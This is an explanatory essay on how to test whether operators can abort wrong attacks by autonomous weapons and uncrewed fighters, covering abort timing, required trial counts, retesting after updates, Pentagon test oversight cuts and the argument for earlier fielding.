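Testers should time an override from when the first evidence of the error appears on the display until the weapon can no longer harm the target. Starting when the operator reacts would leave out the time the operator took to notice the error.

Suppose ten operators each have to abort a wrong attack, and they take 9, 11, 12, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 33 and 60 seconds from the first evidence that it is wrong. If the abort window closes at 26 seconds, two of the ten attacks go ahead, even though the average time of 20 seconds is within the window.

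Leaving out people who never responded makes the average even more misleading. If the slowest operator had never aborted, the average for the other nine would fall to about 16 seconds, and the system would appear faster because someone missed the error. A test report should give the share of wrong attacks that operators stopped in time, along with the slowest times and the conditions in which they occurred.

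### How many trials are enough?

A test without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If an abort fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence, testers solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 trials, p is about 1%. An abort that fails once in 100 attempts would still have about a one-in-20 chance of passing all 300 trials, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

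Even one or two failures increase the number of trials considerably.

| Failures during the test | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Trials needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

These figures assume that the trials are independent, which is rarely true when the same person does several. Ten trials each with 30 pilots are less informative than one trial each with 300 pilots, because a pilot who misunderstands the display may make the same mistake every time. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between one pilot's trials, the 300 trials are equivalent to only about 107 independent ones. Seeing no failures would then not rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%.

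Operators will probably miss far more than 1% of errors, so a smaller test can reveal a serious problem but can't measure it precisely. If 30 pilots each face one wrong attack and 20 stop it in time, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 83%.

Testers also have to combine the results for the mechanism and the operators. If the mechanism works 99.9% of the time but operators use it in time for only 70% of wrong attacks, the abort will stop just under 70% of them. Another 10,000 trials of the mechanism would hardly change that figure. The money would be better spent on improving the display or the training, or on reducing the number of drones each pilot supervises.

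### When an update makes the results out of date

Test results apply only to the version the team tested. A new classifier may make fewer mistakes overall but different ones, which operators haven't learned to recognise. A revised display may put the abort button where another control used to be. If the firing sequence becomes faster, an operator who took 20 seconds to respond in the old test might now be too late.

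The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to check that changes made after the first operational test haven't degraded critical safety features, and to look for new operating states (conditions the system can be in). The Pentagon's operational test office can order extra tests for each new or revised state. If an update changes how the system moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need another operational test. An update that let a drone go directly from "hold" to "act unless vetoed" would justify one. Developers would also need to repeat any formal check of the modes.

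The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly. This is sensible because crews shouldn't have to wait a year for a fix to a dangerous fault, but frequent updates leave little time to retest operators. A developer could run thousands of automated abort trials overnight, but couldn't bring 30 pilots back for a week of testing after every monthly update.

A separate safety kernel would also help, because developers could update the flight software without changing the abort function or the weapon permissions. They would still have to check whether the update shortened the abort window or confused operators. Changes to target labels, warnings or controls should usually lead to new trials with people.

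### Who checks the tests?

The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. This applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the military buys them and whether or not the operational test office oversees the programme. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, officials must also verify before fielding that the interface, training and procedures have been shown to let operators exercise appropriate judgment. The directive doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum time to abort.

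Who judges the evidence therefore matters a great deal. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, gives the Pentagon and lawmakers an independent view of whether weapons work. Under the directive, it oversees the development of testing standards for autonomous weapons and approves operational test plans for the programmes on its list.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had risen to 45 in January 2026, by the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) count. The air warfare section, which would presumably handle uncrewed fighters, had 14 posts before the cuts, four just afterwards and six by January,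 according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

The office oversaw 173 programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 265 in 2024. Some of the programmes no longer overseen had been cancelled or merged, so the smaller staff doesn't explain the whole drop. But employees told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. In June 2026 the office was still analysing its workload and staffing.

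The results have also become harder for the public to find. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. In a letter dated 12 August and published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They pointed out that the 2026 defence act requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. The department called the removal a security measure, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the site without links to them, and published its own copies.

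A separate office is responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons, and its responsible-AI division is also short of staff, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, GAO found, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan, so the delay could leave developers without some of the guidance they are supposed to follow.

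### What is public about overrides on uncrewed fighters

Published flight tests are much better evidence that these aircraft can fly and fire than that people can stop them. Accounts of the 2025 and 2026 missile shots describe attacks that went ahead. Officials called the X-62A's dogfight results impressive but, citing national security, withheld details such as how often the software won.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit the exact length of an abort window or a fault in the radio link. But the Air Force could publish the number of operators it tested, the number of planted errors and the broad range of success rates without revealing how to defeat the aircraft. Independent testers with security clearances could examine the rest, if there were enough of them.

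### The case for fielding sooner

Hegseth argued that redundant work in the test office slowed the delivery of good weapons, and that the reorganisation would save $300 million a year. The services still test their own weapons. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

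Developers have a stronger reason than saving money to limit testing before an aircraft enters service. If uncrewed fighters protect pilots as well as Frank Kendall's account of the simulations suggests, every year of delay could lead to more deaths in a war. Crews also find problems that no test team anticipated, and developers can correct software more quickly once squadrons are using it. Requiring thousands of trials for every function could keep a useful aircraft out of service while an enemy fields a worse one.

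Critics reply that undocumented faults remain, and crews may discover them in combat, as happened with the USS Gettysburg's identification equipment. A service that has promised to deliver an aircraft by a certain date also has a reason to interpret doubtful test results generously.

The critics are especially persuasive about overrides, because ordinary use reveals little about them. A squadron will quickly notice if a drone burns too much fuel, but the squadron could fly for years without needing to abort a wrong attack. The Air Force could still field the aircraft early for patrols, surveillance and attacks that require consent, with only one drone proposing an attack at a time. It could allow more proposals at once, or attacks that proceed without consent, after squadron pilots had shown in seeded trials that they could stop wrong attacks.
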